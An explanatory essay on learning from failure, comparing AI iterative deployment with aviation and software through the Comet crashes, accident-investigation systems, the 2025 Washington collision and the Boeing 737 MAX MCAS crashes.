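# Learning from Failure in Aviation, Software Deployment and AI: Release Speed, Cost and Reversal

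## What it takes to learn from failure

Many technologies became safe largely because people used them, saw how they failed and fixed them. Some AI developers and policymakers expect AI to become safe in the same way, with companies releasing a model, finding what goes wrong and fixing it, so that each model is safer than the last. They cite aviation and software as precedents. After a plane crash, investigators establish the cause, and regulators make every operator of the same type of aircraft correct it. Engineers at large software companies release small changes, often to a few users first, and quickly undo the ones that cause trouble.

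The AI version is called iterative deployment, which means releasing successive AI models and using what people learn from each to make the next safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of the company's principles, briefly argues for it. OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so developers can "learn from the current system" how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It used to think that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) would arrive in a single jump. On that view, developers could only practise for the jump by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to deserve, which is why OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2.

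Lessons from one system's failures carry over to the next only if the two systems are similar enough. OpenAI describes insights from earlier models, or from different training methods, as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also foresees models too risky for general release, which it might test in secure settings or give only to trusted users.

### The learning loop

A learning loop has four stages: detecting a failure, explaining it, correcting it, and spreading the correction to every system in use. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of risky technologies in the United States first published in 1986, gives an example from farming. Soon after farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed damage to their bees. Orchard owners needed the bees for pollination but doubted the claim at first. Entomologists then put netting around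 a tree and its bees, sprayed as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to spray only after the trees had finished blossoming, and orchard owners soon did, a decade or two after beekeepers first noticed the damage.

Learning from a failure can go wrong at any stage. Operators may see a symptom for months and attribute it to something else, engineers may settle on the wrong cause and make a repair that doesn't fix the fault, or a good repair may never reach some of the machines that need it. The order of the stages can also change. If engineers can restore the previous version of a program (a rollback), they can stop the harm before looking for its cause.

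Four quantities describe how a loop performs:

- The detection lag is the time from the first sign of a fault to its recognition by people able to act on it.
- The correction lag is the time from the first sign to the correction being in place everywhere, so it includes the detection lag.
- The release interval is the time between one new version or design and the next.
- Exposure is how much people use the system while the fault is present, in flights, requests or conversations.

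Most of these go into a rough estimate of what a fault costs while people are still dealing with it:

*Expected harm before correction = failure rate per use × uses per day × correction lag in days × cost per failure*

Suppose a fault causes one failure per million uses and takes 60 days to correct. A fleet that makes 500 flights a day will make 30,000 flights in that time, so the expected number of failures is 0.03. If each failure would kill 150 people, the expected harm is 4.5 deaths. An online service with 100 million uses a day would have 6,000 failures over the same 60 days, though each might do very little harm. If its engineers corrected the fault in an hour, there would be about four failures.

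The formula counts harm only after the first sign of the fault, so it leaves out any harm that came with that sign. In the aircraft example, if the first sign is a crash, the formula leaves out the 150 people who died in it. A fast loop cannot prevent those deaths, so it helps most when the first sign is a precursor, meaning a lesser event that shows the same fault before it causes serious harm. The formula is also an average, so it gives the same result for a thousand small failures and for one failure that does a thousand times as much harm as each of them, even if the large failure would leave nobody able to make the correction.

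A second formula compares the speed of correction with the speed of development:

*Successors per correction = correction lag ÷ release interval*

The result is the number of new versions that arrive while people are still correcting the old one. If a manufacturer brings out a new aircraft design every ten years and needs one year to correct a fault, the figure is 0.1, and its designers can build the lesson into the next aircraft with years to spare. If an AI developer needs two months for a correction and releases a model every month, the figure is 2. Two successors are then in use before the lesson is complete, and either may have the same fault or a new one. (A high figure need not be alarming by itself. A company that changes its website many times a day will often have several successors per correction, but each is almost the same program as the last. The figure matters more when successive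 versions differ a lot, which is where OpenAI's caveat about carrying lessons forward applies.)

### How much use it takes to see a fault

Detecting a fault depends first on how often people use the system. If a fault causes a failure with probability *p* on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure therefore takes about 3 ÷ *p* uses. For a fault that causes a failure once in a million uses, that is about 3 million uses.

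A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying five times a day, takes about 16 years to complete 3 million flights. A fleet of 5,000 would take four months, but a new design starts with only a few aircraft. A service used 100 million times a day reaches 3 million uses in about 43 minutes. On this measure, AI services look much more like software than like aircraft, which is a point in favour of learning from their use.

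If a system is used 3 million times without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in a million. This standard is hard to reach for very rare accidents. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a safety goal for reactors. For a reactor with two hundred people living within a mile, the goal implied that an accident killing one person should happen at most once in ten thousand years of operation. An industry of 100 reactors would have to run for about 300 years without such an accident to show that it met the goal, which agrees with Morone and Woodhouse's figure of "hundreds of years". For an accident that kills a hundred people, the goal implied a limit of once in a million years of operation, and the industry would have to run for 30,000 years without one.

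Regulators can try to calculate such risks instead. In fault tree analysis, engineers list the sequences of malfunctions that could end in an accident, estimate the probability of each step from experience with pumps, pipes and power supplies, and combine the estimates into an overall risk. Morone and Woodhouse doubt that this can replace experience. The analysts may miss a sequence, or treat two safety systems as independent when one fault could disable both, and they have little evidence for estimating operator error. Only experience could verify the result, and there is almost none with accidents this rare.

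All of these figures hold only if somebody recognises the failure when it occurs. An airliner crash is obvious, but a bad answer from an AI model may pass for a good one, or reach a user who wanted it. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers roughly the first two years in which outside developers could use its language model GPT-3. OpenAI's staff had prepared mainly for misuse they expected, such as misleading political content. They then stopped hundreds of actors misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. The staff had also limited the length of outputs, because earlier influence campaigns had relied on long articles. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on rule violations.

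This is decent evidence for iterative deployment, since the company's earlier research had given these problems less prominence. It is also evidence that exposure to real use does not guarantee that a company will recognize problems. OpenAI concedes that it was slower to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy. A failure can occur within a service's first hour and still go undetected for months if the people monitoring the service are looking for something else. It also helped that most of the early surprises were ones a company could survive and correct.

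### When trial and error is a sound policy

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the technology policy scholar David Collingridge, describes a "dilemma of control" that makes it hard to learn safely from mistakes. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that change has become "costly and slow". His example was the car, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol.

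Collingridge advised dealing with this problem by preferring decisions that are easy to correct. He did not think better forecasting would solve it. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his definition of such a decision as one in which people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does only small damage, which they can put right at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features he thought made a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied the list to nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among other cases. He also saw social obstacles. Competitors may put all their effort into improving one version of a technology and stop exploring alternatives, and experts with a stake in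 it may shield it from criticism.

Croy raises a good objection to Collingridge's case for keeping technology correctable. Doing so costs money, which is wasted if the mistakes turn out to be trivial. A developer therefore cannot decide how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be, but Collingridge's case starts from the claim that nobody can predict this early on. Croy makes a weaker recommendation, that developers working on several options should make sure some of them are correctable. The objection seems right for something like a power station, where designing for later changes is expensive. It is much weaker where reversing a change costs almost nothing, as is often true of software, because a developer then hardly needs a forecast to justify keeping that option.

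*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later response to Collingridge, treats the conflict between knowledge and control as a matter of degree. Societies have tended to manage a risk better when they understood its cause, even if the technology was new. The explanation stage of the loop therefore has some value of its own, because knowing the mechanism behind a failure lets people identify which other systems it threatens, which they can't do from the symptom alone.

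Morone and Woodhouse studied five cases of American regulation: toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They name two conditions for trial and error to work well. The effects of errors must be "bearably mild", and intelligible feedback must arrive fairly soon. Many environmental risks meet neither condition. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate, and a poisoned aquifer can take centuries to recover. Quick feedback can also mislead. If a police department puts more officers on patrol and crime then falls, the cause may be the patrols or the economy.

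For such cases, Morone and Woodhouse advise changing the problem until trial and error becomes safe. Their best example is the research on recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists splice from one organism into another) in the 1970s. Regulators banned the riskiest experiments and required containment for the rest according to the danger. Scientists then tested worst cases, and regulators relaxed the rules step by step as results came in. Where feedback is too slow, people can try several options at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium. Morone and Woodhouse accept that air traffic control comes close to freedom from error, but they call it an exception that other fields cannot generally copy, because controllers have nearly complete information and only a limited number of things can go wrong.

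Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, had more faith in unplanned trial and error. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written just after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, he denied that the accident refuted his thesis that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harm, with resilience, which means learning from harm how to recover. Short (1990), reviewing the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reports that Wildavsky made a strong case for resilience except where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is and which remedy is effective. Resilience takes less foresight but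 needs large reserves of knowledge, wealth and organisational capacity.

Wildavsky also held that a whole system stays safe only if its parts are free to take risks and fail. A staged release, in which a company gives a change to a small share of users before the rest, follows the same logic. But Short points out that backups protect the whole only as long as their failures are independent. Identical copies of a program do not fail independently, because they all share the same faults.

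Short thinks Wildavsky goes too far. People discovered many hazards through scientific study and careful monitoring, often led by governments, and might have missed them if they had waited for ordinary use to reveal them. Trial and error can also be unfair, because the people who suffer from an error are often not those who chose to run the trial. Still, Wildavsky's position is closer to Morone and Woodhouse's than it looks. He wanted society to "sample the unknown in small doses", which is close to asking that errors be bearable, and he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. They differ mainly over what to do when nobody knows whether a dose is small. Morone and Woodhouse would assume the worst until tests show otherwise, while Wildavsky thought that such caution usually reduces safety more than it improves it.

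Three conditions for learning from failure come out of this literature: the failures are bearable for the society learning from them, feedback is fast and clear, and changes are easy to reverse. A plane crash is not bearable for the people on board, but aviation could learn from crashes because each one left investigators, manufacturers and other aircraft in place. Reversing a change does not necessarily undo the harm it caused. An engineer can restore last week's version of a program, but this does not return money that customers lost in the meantime or make leaked information secret again.

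## The Comet crashes and the system of accident investigation

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. The state-owned British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) put it into service on 2 May 1952. In the first months of 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people. After the first crash, BOAC resumed flights with the government's permission, although nobody knew the cause. Engineers worked out the cause only after the second crash, and the designers of later jets used what they learned.

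### Flying again without a cause

The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of its time, so its cabin had to hold in air at a much higher pressure than the air outside. On each flight, the metal skin stretched as the plane climbed and relaxed as it descended. Metal that can bear a steady load may still crack if a smaller load is applied and removed enough times. Engineers call this cracking fatigue.

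According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland and most outside experts assumed that a cabin able to survive twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue in service. By 1953 regulators were starting to doubt this, so de Havilland repeatedly applied the working pressure to the front section of a cabin. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 applications. A Comet would make only about 10,000 flights in its working life, so the company's engineers thought they had an ample margin.

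On 10 January 1954 a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped its Comet passenger flights and set up a committee under Charles Abell, one of its senior engineers. The other members came from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which advised the minister on whether aircraft were fit to fly. Most of the wreckage was still on the seabed, so the committee worked from a list of possible causes, which included vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, fatigue, a sudden loss of cabin pressure, and fire. The members thought fire was the most likely. Engineers then made many modifications, including fitting steel plates around parts of the engines in case a turbine blade broke, although no blade in that type of engine had ever broken.

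Fatigue and loss of pressure, two items on the list, were close to the truth, but the committee mainly considered fatigue in the wing and loss of pressure through the window panels. De Havilland's designers still believed that the 18,000 applications had shown that the cabin was safe.

The people who approved the Comet's return to service knew that they had not found the cause of the Elba crash. The chairman of the Air Registration Board wrote to the minister that the modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". A second advisory body, the Air Safety Board, could not rule out that the crash had the same cause as the loss of another Comet near Calcutta in May 1953. An Indian court had attributed that loss to a storm. The board recommended flying anyway, because engineers had done "everything humanly possible". Passengers flew on Comets again from 23 March.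 On 8 April, 16 days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. BOAC stopped flights at once, and the minister withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness within four days.

The officials did not expect the navy to recover much more wreckage, so waiting may have seemed pointless to them. But the test that eventually found the fault needed only a Comet that BOAC already had.

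### The tank at Farnborough

The government asked the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough, to investigate. On 18 April its director, Arnold Hall, decided to test a complete cabin for fatigue. His staff had two main reasons to suspect the cabin. The two aircraft had broken up in similar circumstances, each near the top of its climb, and the modifications made after Elba seemed to rule out many other causes. Returning the Comet to service had therefore helped narrow down the cause, but it had also put passengers at risk.

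Engineers enclosed the cabin of a Comet in a tank and filled both with water. They pumped more water into the cabin until it matched the pressure in flight, let it out, and repeated the cycle. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin that bursts tears without exploding, and engineers can see where the tear began. In air, the same failure would have been like the explosion of a 500-pound bomb.

The skin of the Comet in the tank split at the corner of an escape-hatch window after 3,060 flights, 1,230 in the air and 1,830 simulated in the tank. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900. The difference did not trouble the Farnborough engineers, since experience suggested that the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures could vary ninefold when stresses were high. Measurements then put the stress at the edge of the window above 40,000 pounds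 per square inch. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin and missed the higher stress at the edge. Later that summer an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the Elba aircraft's cabin roof, and experts found signs of fatigue at the corner of a window there too.

De Havilland's own test piece had lasted so much longer because of an earlier test, according to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The company had used the same piece to prove that the cabin could take twice its working pressure. That overload permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which reduced the stress there in every later cycle. No Comet in service had been through this, so the test piece was much more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft it represented. The court of inquiry more cautiously called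 this at least a partial explanation. From July 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

A public inquiry sat from 19 October to 24 November 1954 and reported in February 1955. It found that fatigue had caused the Elba crash and that no one had been negligent. Very little of the Naples aircraft was recovered from the seabed, so the cause of that crash remained a strong inference. The minister told Parliament that he accepted all the inquiry's recommendations and conceded that the Comet 1 could not return to airline use without "extensive and costly modifications" (Hansard, 1955). Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* gives the dates of the tank failure and of the first transatlantic flights by the Comet 4, the redesigned successor.

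| Date | Event | Days since the Elba crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 1954 | First crash, near Elba | 0 |
| 23 March 1954 | Passenger flights resume | 72 |
| 8 April 1954 | Second crash, near Naples; BOAC stops flights | 88 |
| 12 April 1954 | Minister withdraws the certificate | 92 |
| By 24 June 1954 | Cabin fails in the tank | 165 |
| 1 February 1955 | Inquiry reports | 387 |
| 4 October 1958 | Comet 4 enters service | 1,728 |

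The detection lag was about five and a half months, counting from the Elba crash. The FAA's case history lists no precursors, but the crack of September 1953, which also began at a window corner, was arguably one. If it counts as the first sign, the lag was nine months. The correction lag was about three months if correction means grounding the fleet for good, and 4.7 years if it means putting a sound Comet into airline service. Grounding was enough to stop the deaths, and airlines could do it because they had older aircraft to use instead.

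The slow pace of aircraft development also helped. No other jet airliner entered service until after the inquiry reported, so every later design could use its findings. Boeing, for example, built its 707 so that if one part of the structure cracked, other parts would carry the load.

Fatigue also complicates the earlier estimate of how much use it takes to see a fault, because that estimate assumed that each use carries the same risk. A Comet's risk grew with every flight, so a large fleet of new Comets could have flown safely for months without its owners learning much about that risk. By April 1954 Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours, or just under 9,000 flights if the Elba aircraft's average was typical, and nearly all of those flights had ended safely.

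### How investigation works now

The aircraft lost near Elba carried no flight recorder, so investigators had to infer its last moments from wreckage and bodies. In 1954 David Warren, an Australian scientist who had been thinking about the Comet losses, proposed a crash-proof device to record cockpit voices and instrument readings. Governments began to require flight recorders on airliners a few years later. Investigators who have a recording can often establish within weeks what an aircraft did and what its crew said, even if they need much longer to explain why.

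The Comet case also shows why it matters who investigates. The committee that prepared the aircraft's return to service consisted of the airline, the manufacturer and the board that had approved it. All three had a stake in the Comet's success and had already accepted the misleading test, though there is no evidence of bad faith. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, while the FAA writes and enforces the rules. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 because investigators might need to criticise the department, which includes the FAA. Some people want to create a similar board for AI.

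The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted international standards for accident investigation in 1951, before the Comet crashes. The standards are Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation. The purpose of an investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. National laws give investigators the power to obtain evidence. In the United States, nobody may use the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) about a cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

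Investigators can only recommend changes, but regulators can order them by issuing an airworthiness directive, which legally requires operators to inspect, change or stop flying a type of aircraft. The deadline may be the next flight or several years away. The country responsible for a design sends its directives to the other countries where the type is registered, so a finding in one country can reach every operator. This spreading stage of the learning loop is unusually complete in aviation because every airliner has a registration, a known owner and a maintenance record.

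Under Annex 13, the country in charge of an investigation should also send ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final report within 12 months, or else an interim statement each year. The Comet inquiry would have missed the 12-month target for the Elba crash by about three weeks. Many modern investigations miss it by far more. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, reported that only 96 of 214 investigations from 2018 to 2022 met the requirements, and 31 produced a final report in under a year (IATA, 2023). According to figures presented at ICAO in 2025, nearly a quarter of the accidents of 2018 still had no final report.

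The first deadline seems easier to meet. The Oman Observer's *IATA calls for timely accident reports to boost aviation safety* (2025) records that investigators in India met it after an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, but the Flight Safety Foundation reported in July 2026 that the investigation was still going on. Regulators can act on early findings, so a late final report need not delay a correction. Until it is published, however, airlines and designers elsewhere lack the full explanation they need to judge whether their own aircraft have the same weakness.

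### Learning before the crash

In 1992 ICAO extended Annex 13 to serious incidents, which are events with a high probability of an accident. By its definition, a serious incident differs from an accident "only in the result". Serious incidents are easier to investigate than accidents because the aircraft is usually intact, the crew can explain what they did, and there is less public pressure.

The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) has used the extension heavily. Its *30 years of investigating Serious Incidents* (2025) covers field investigations from mid-2003 to mid-2023. AAIB inspectors investigated 279 incidents and serious incidents and 126 accidents involving commercial flights and a few emergency-service flights. They made safety recommendations after 116 of the incidents and 65 of the accidents, so most of the investigations that led to recommendations were of incidents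 rather than accidents.

In 2007, an Airbus A340 lost power in an engine because fuel had stopped moving between its tanks, and the crew had received no warning. The plane landed safely at Amsterdam. The investigation led to redesigned fuel systems on the A340 and A380, and to a new certification requirement that large aircraft have independent low-fuel warnings.

In 2017, a Boeing 737 took off from Belfast with its flight computer set to an outside temperature of −52°C instead of the actual 16°C. The engines therefore delivered only 60% of their maximum thrust. The aircraft left the ground at the very end of the runway and struck a light 36 centimetres tall, then flew on to Corfu undamaged. The same fault could have killed many people if there had been a hill or a building beyond the runway.

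Other countries are less thorough. *Publication of Final Reports*, by the pilots' federation IFALPA, cites data on 448 accidents and serious incidents from 2018 to 2022 that required a report under Annex 13. Investigators had completed 160 of those reports.

Many precursors leave no damage, and only the people involved know about them. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

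The FAA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has operated since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report errors and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and passes on warnings. A person who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or the suspension of a licence, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Under this arrangement, called non-punitive reporting, the FAA gives up some punishment in exchange for information that people would otherwise keep to themselves. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often something happens, but the reports can still reveal a hazard that nobody was looking for.

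### How far the risk fell, and why

Flying has become much safer since the Comet. In *Airline safety*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Reyes (2024) calculated the chance that a passenger who boards a randomly chosen flight will die on it in an accident or attack. Worldwide, this risk fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement.

The fatal accident rate has continued to fall in recent years, though not steadily. IATA (2026) puts it at one per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million for 2012–2016. In July 2026 ICAO reported that scheduled airlines had four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten the year before, although deaths rose from 296 to 387, or 78 per billion passengers. The Air India crash alone accounted for 260 of the 2025 deaths, so a single year's figure is weak evidence of the trend.

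Investigation accounts for only part of this decline, and nobody can say exactly how much. Jet engines were far more reliable than the piston engines they replaced. Radar and satellite navigation made it easier to know where an aircraft was, simulators let crews practise emergencies, and certification standards rose. ICAO still counts warning technology, training and government oversight among the main means of preventing accidents. Some of these improvements came out of investigations. The FAA, for instance, ordered large airliners to carry ground-proximity warning systems after the 1974 crash in Virginia. Others, such as better engines, would probably have come anyway because they also saved airlines money.

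Regional figures also suggest that an airline's safety depends on much more than whether its own government finishes its accident reports. According to IATA, countries in North Asia completed 67% of their reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, completed 81%, but airlines registered there had over 12 times as many accidents per flight as North Asian airlines in 2021–2025. This may be partly because findings reach other countries through manufacturers and airworthiness directives, so an airline can benefit from investigations its own government never carried out. African countries completed only 19% of their reports, and African airlines had the highest accident rate. Weak aviation authorities could explain both.

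Fewer accidents have also made it harder to learn from crashes. IATA notes that there was one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025, and that many countries seem to have lost the capacity to investigate accidents properly. As crashes become rarer, the system depends more on whether people act on warning signs before an accident.

### The collision near Washington

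On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. In March 2025 the NTSB reported that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile and 400 vertical feet of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The data had existed for more than three years before the collision, so the detection lag in this case was mostly a failure to examine it.

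Investigators explained the collision quickly. In January 2026, about a year after it happened, the NTSB concluded that the FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from airliners. The FAA had also failed to review its data or act on recommendations to move the helicopters away. According to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, the investigation produced 50 recommendations to the FAA and others.

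Correction has been much slower. On 14 September 2026 the NTSB called the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations "unacceptable". *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) explains that the board uses that label when an agency disagrees, offers an alternative the board considers inadequate, or takes too long. The FAA had, however, issued a directive to keep helicopters and airliners apart and completed reviews of helicopter routes in four cities, with more under way.

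The main dispute was over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn a crew about nearby traffic. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said it could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The board wanted the FAA to require the equipment, as it had urged before, but the FAA had not said whether it would.

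This is a drawback of separating investigators from regulators. The NTSB could criticise the FAA freely because it was independent, but it had to rely on the FAA to make the changes. One argument for leaving the decision with the regulator is that it has to consider what new equipment will cost and whether the money would save more lives elsewhere. That argument is weaker when the regulator doesn't decide. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in July that the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. Congress had not settled the matter either. The Senate passed one bill unanimously in December 2025, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House under a fast-track procedure. In April 2026 the House passed a different bill by 396 to 10. When the NTSB gave its verdict in September, 593 days after the collision, airlines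 still had no legal duty to install the equipment.

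## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Airbus A320 software recall

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. Within nine days, Boeing and the FAA had connected the crash to flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. When BOAC returned the Comet to service in 1954, by contrast, nobody knew why the first aircraft had broken up. Boeing and the FAA let airlines keep flying the MAX while Boeing rewrote the software, and a second one crashed 132 days after the first. The two crashes killed 346 people.

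In November 2025 Airbus found a fault in the flight-control software of its A320 family that could also push the nose down. Twenty-nine days after the incident that revealed the fault, regulators ordered airlines to remove the software, and airlines corrected nearly all the affected aircraft within three more days. Nobody died. Airbus had a large advantage because airlines could go back to the previous version of the software.

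### How one sensor could push the nose down

The 737 MAX entered airline service in May 2017 as the latest version of a design from the 1960s. Boeing gave it larger engines and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. If an aircraft's nose points too far above the oncoming air, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, a small movable wing at the tail. The company wanted the MAX to handle like older 737s so that their pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

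A sensor on each side of the MAX measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down even when the aircraft was flying normally. Pilots could raise the nose with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS would push it down again five seconds later if the reading was still high. To stop MCAS for good, they had to disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two cut-off switches, after which they had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

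Some Boeing employees had noticed parts of this danger years earlier, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond in four seconds. In June 2016 a Boeing employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and an engineer replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. The committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the simulator test. The US transport department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA did not fully understand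 Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The last warning came on 28 October 2018, the day before that crash, when a Lion Air 737 MAX left Denpasar with a refurbished sensor that a mechanic had just installed. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cut-off switches, and they flew on safely to Jakarta. The captain recorded several of the cockpit warnings in the maintenance log, but not that the crew had used the switches.

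The next morning the aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. As in the 1974 crash near Dulles, the crew knew nothing about a hazard that an earlier crew had survived, and this time the earlier crew had even found the remedy.

### Pilots as the temporary fix

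On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings. The next day, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. The agency required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual, but did not require any change to the aircraft. If the stabiliser moved by itself and certain warnings appeared, pilots were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included using the two cut-off switches.

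Neither document mentioned MCAS. FAA staff had named it in a draft of the directive and then removed the name. Stephen Dickson, who later became the FAA's administrator, told the House committee that the name did not appear in the manuals and might have confused pilots in an emergency. It was missing from the manuals because Boeing had asked the FAA for permission to leave it out. Most MAX pilots first learned of MCAS from a message Boeing sent to airlines on 10 November.

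The FAA's reasoning has some merit, since a crew with a few seconds to act needs to know what to do more than why. But the pilots first have to recognise the emergency, and an MCAS failure did not look much like the runaway stabiliser they had learned about. MCAS pushed the nose down, stopped when the pilots countered it, and then started again. The false reading also set off other alarms, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The FAA listed nine possible signs in the directive, but one of them, an alert that the two sensors disagreed, worked on fewer than a fifth of MAX aircraft. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient", partly because the FAA had not required any training on MCAS.

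On 3 December 2018 FAA staff estimated how many MAX aircraft would crash if these instructions remained the only protection. Even assuming that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly, they projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The FAA expected Boeing to have new software ready by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying in the meantime. The committee could not establish which of the agency's senior officials had seen the estimate.

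The case for grounding the aircraft was less obvious than the FAA's figure of fifteen crashes suggests, because the risk over a few months looked much smaller. If the risk was the same for every aircraft in every year, the FAA's figure amounts to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. A fleet of 387, the number in service by March 2019, would fly about 260 aircraft-years in the eight months to the end of July. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another crash before the new software arrived was therefore about 3%.

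The calculation's weak point was its assumption that only one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly. By December the FAA knew of two flights on which a false reading had triggered MCAS. One had crashed, and the crew of the other had needed help from a third pilot. Two flights are a tiny sample, and the new instructions should have improved the odds of a correct response, but nobody had tested by how much. If half of all crews failed to respond correctly, the same calculation would give more than one expected crash by the end of July.

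Boeing also counted on the pilots. On 27 November, its officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that MCAS did not depend on a single sensor, because they considered the trained pilot part of the system and its backup. The officials expected to finish the new software in perhaps six weeks. In January 2019, Boeing proposed that pilots only have to read about the revised MCAS, and the FAA scheduled simulator sessions for 13 March to evaluate the proposal. Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the original software.

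On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. One of its sensors began giving false readings soon after take-off, and MCAS activated four times. Ethiopian investigators established from the flight recorder that the crew had used the cut-off switches. The crew then could not turn the stabiliser by hand, probably because the aircraft's speed made the force of the air on the tail too great. Power to the stabiliser's motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. The FAA's instructions therefore failed even though the crew had carried out the central step.

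On 12 March the FAA's acting head said the agency had found no basis for grounding the MAX, although authorities in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had already grounded it. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, the day it had set for the simulator sessions.

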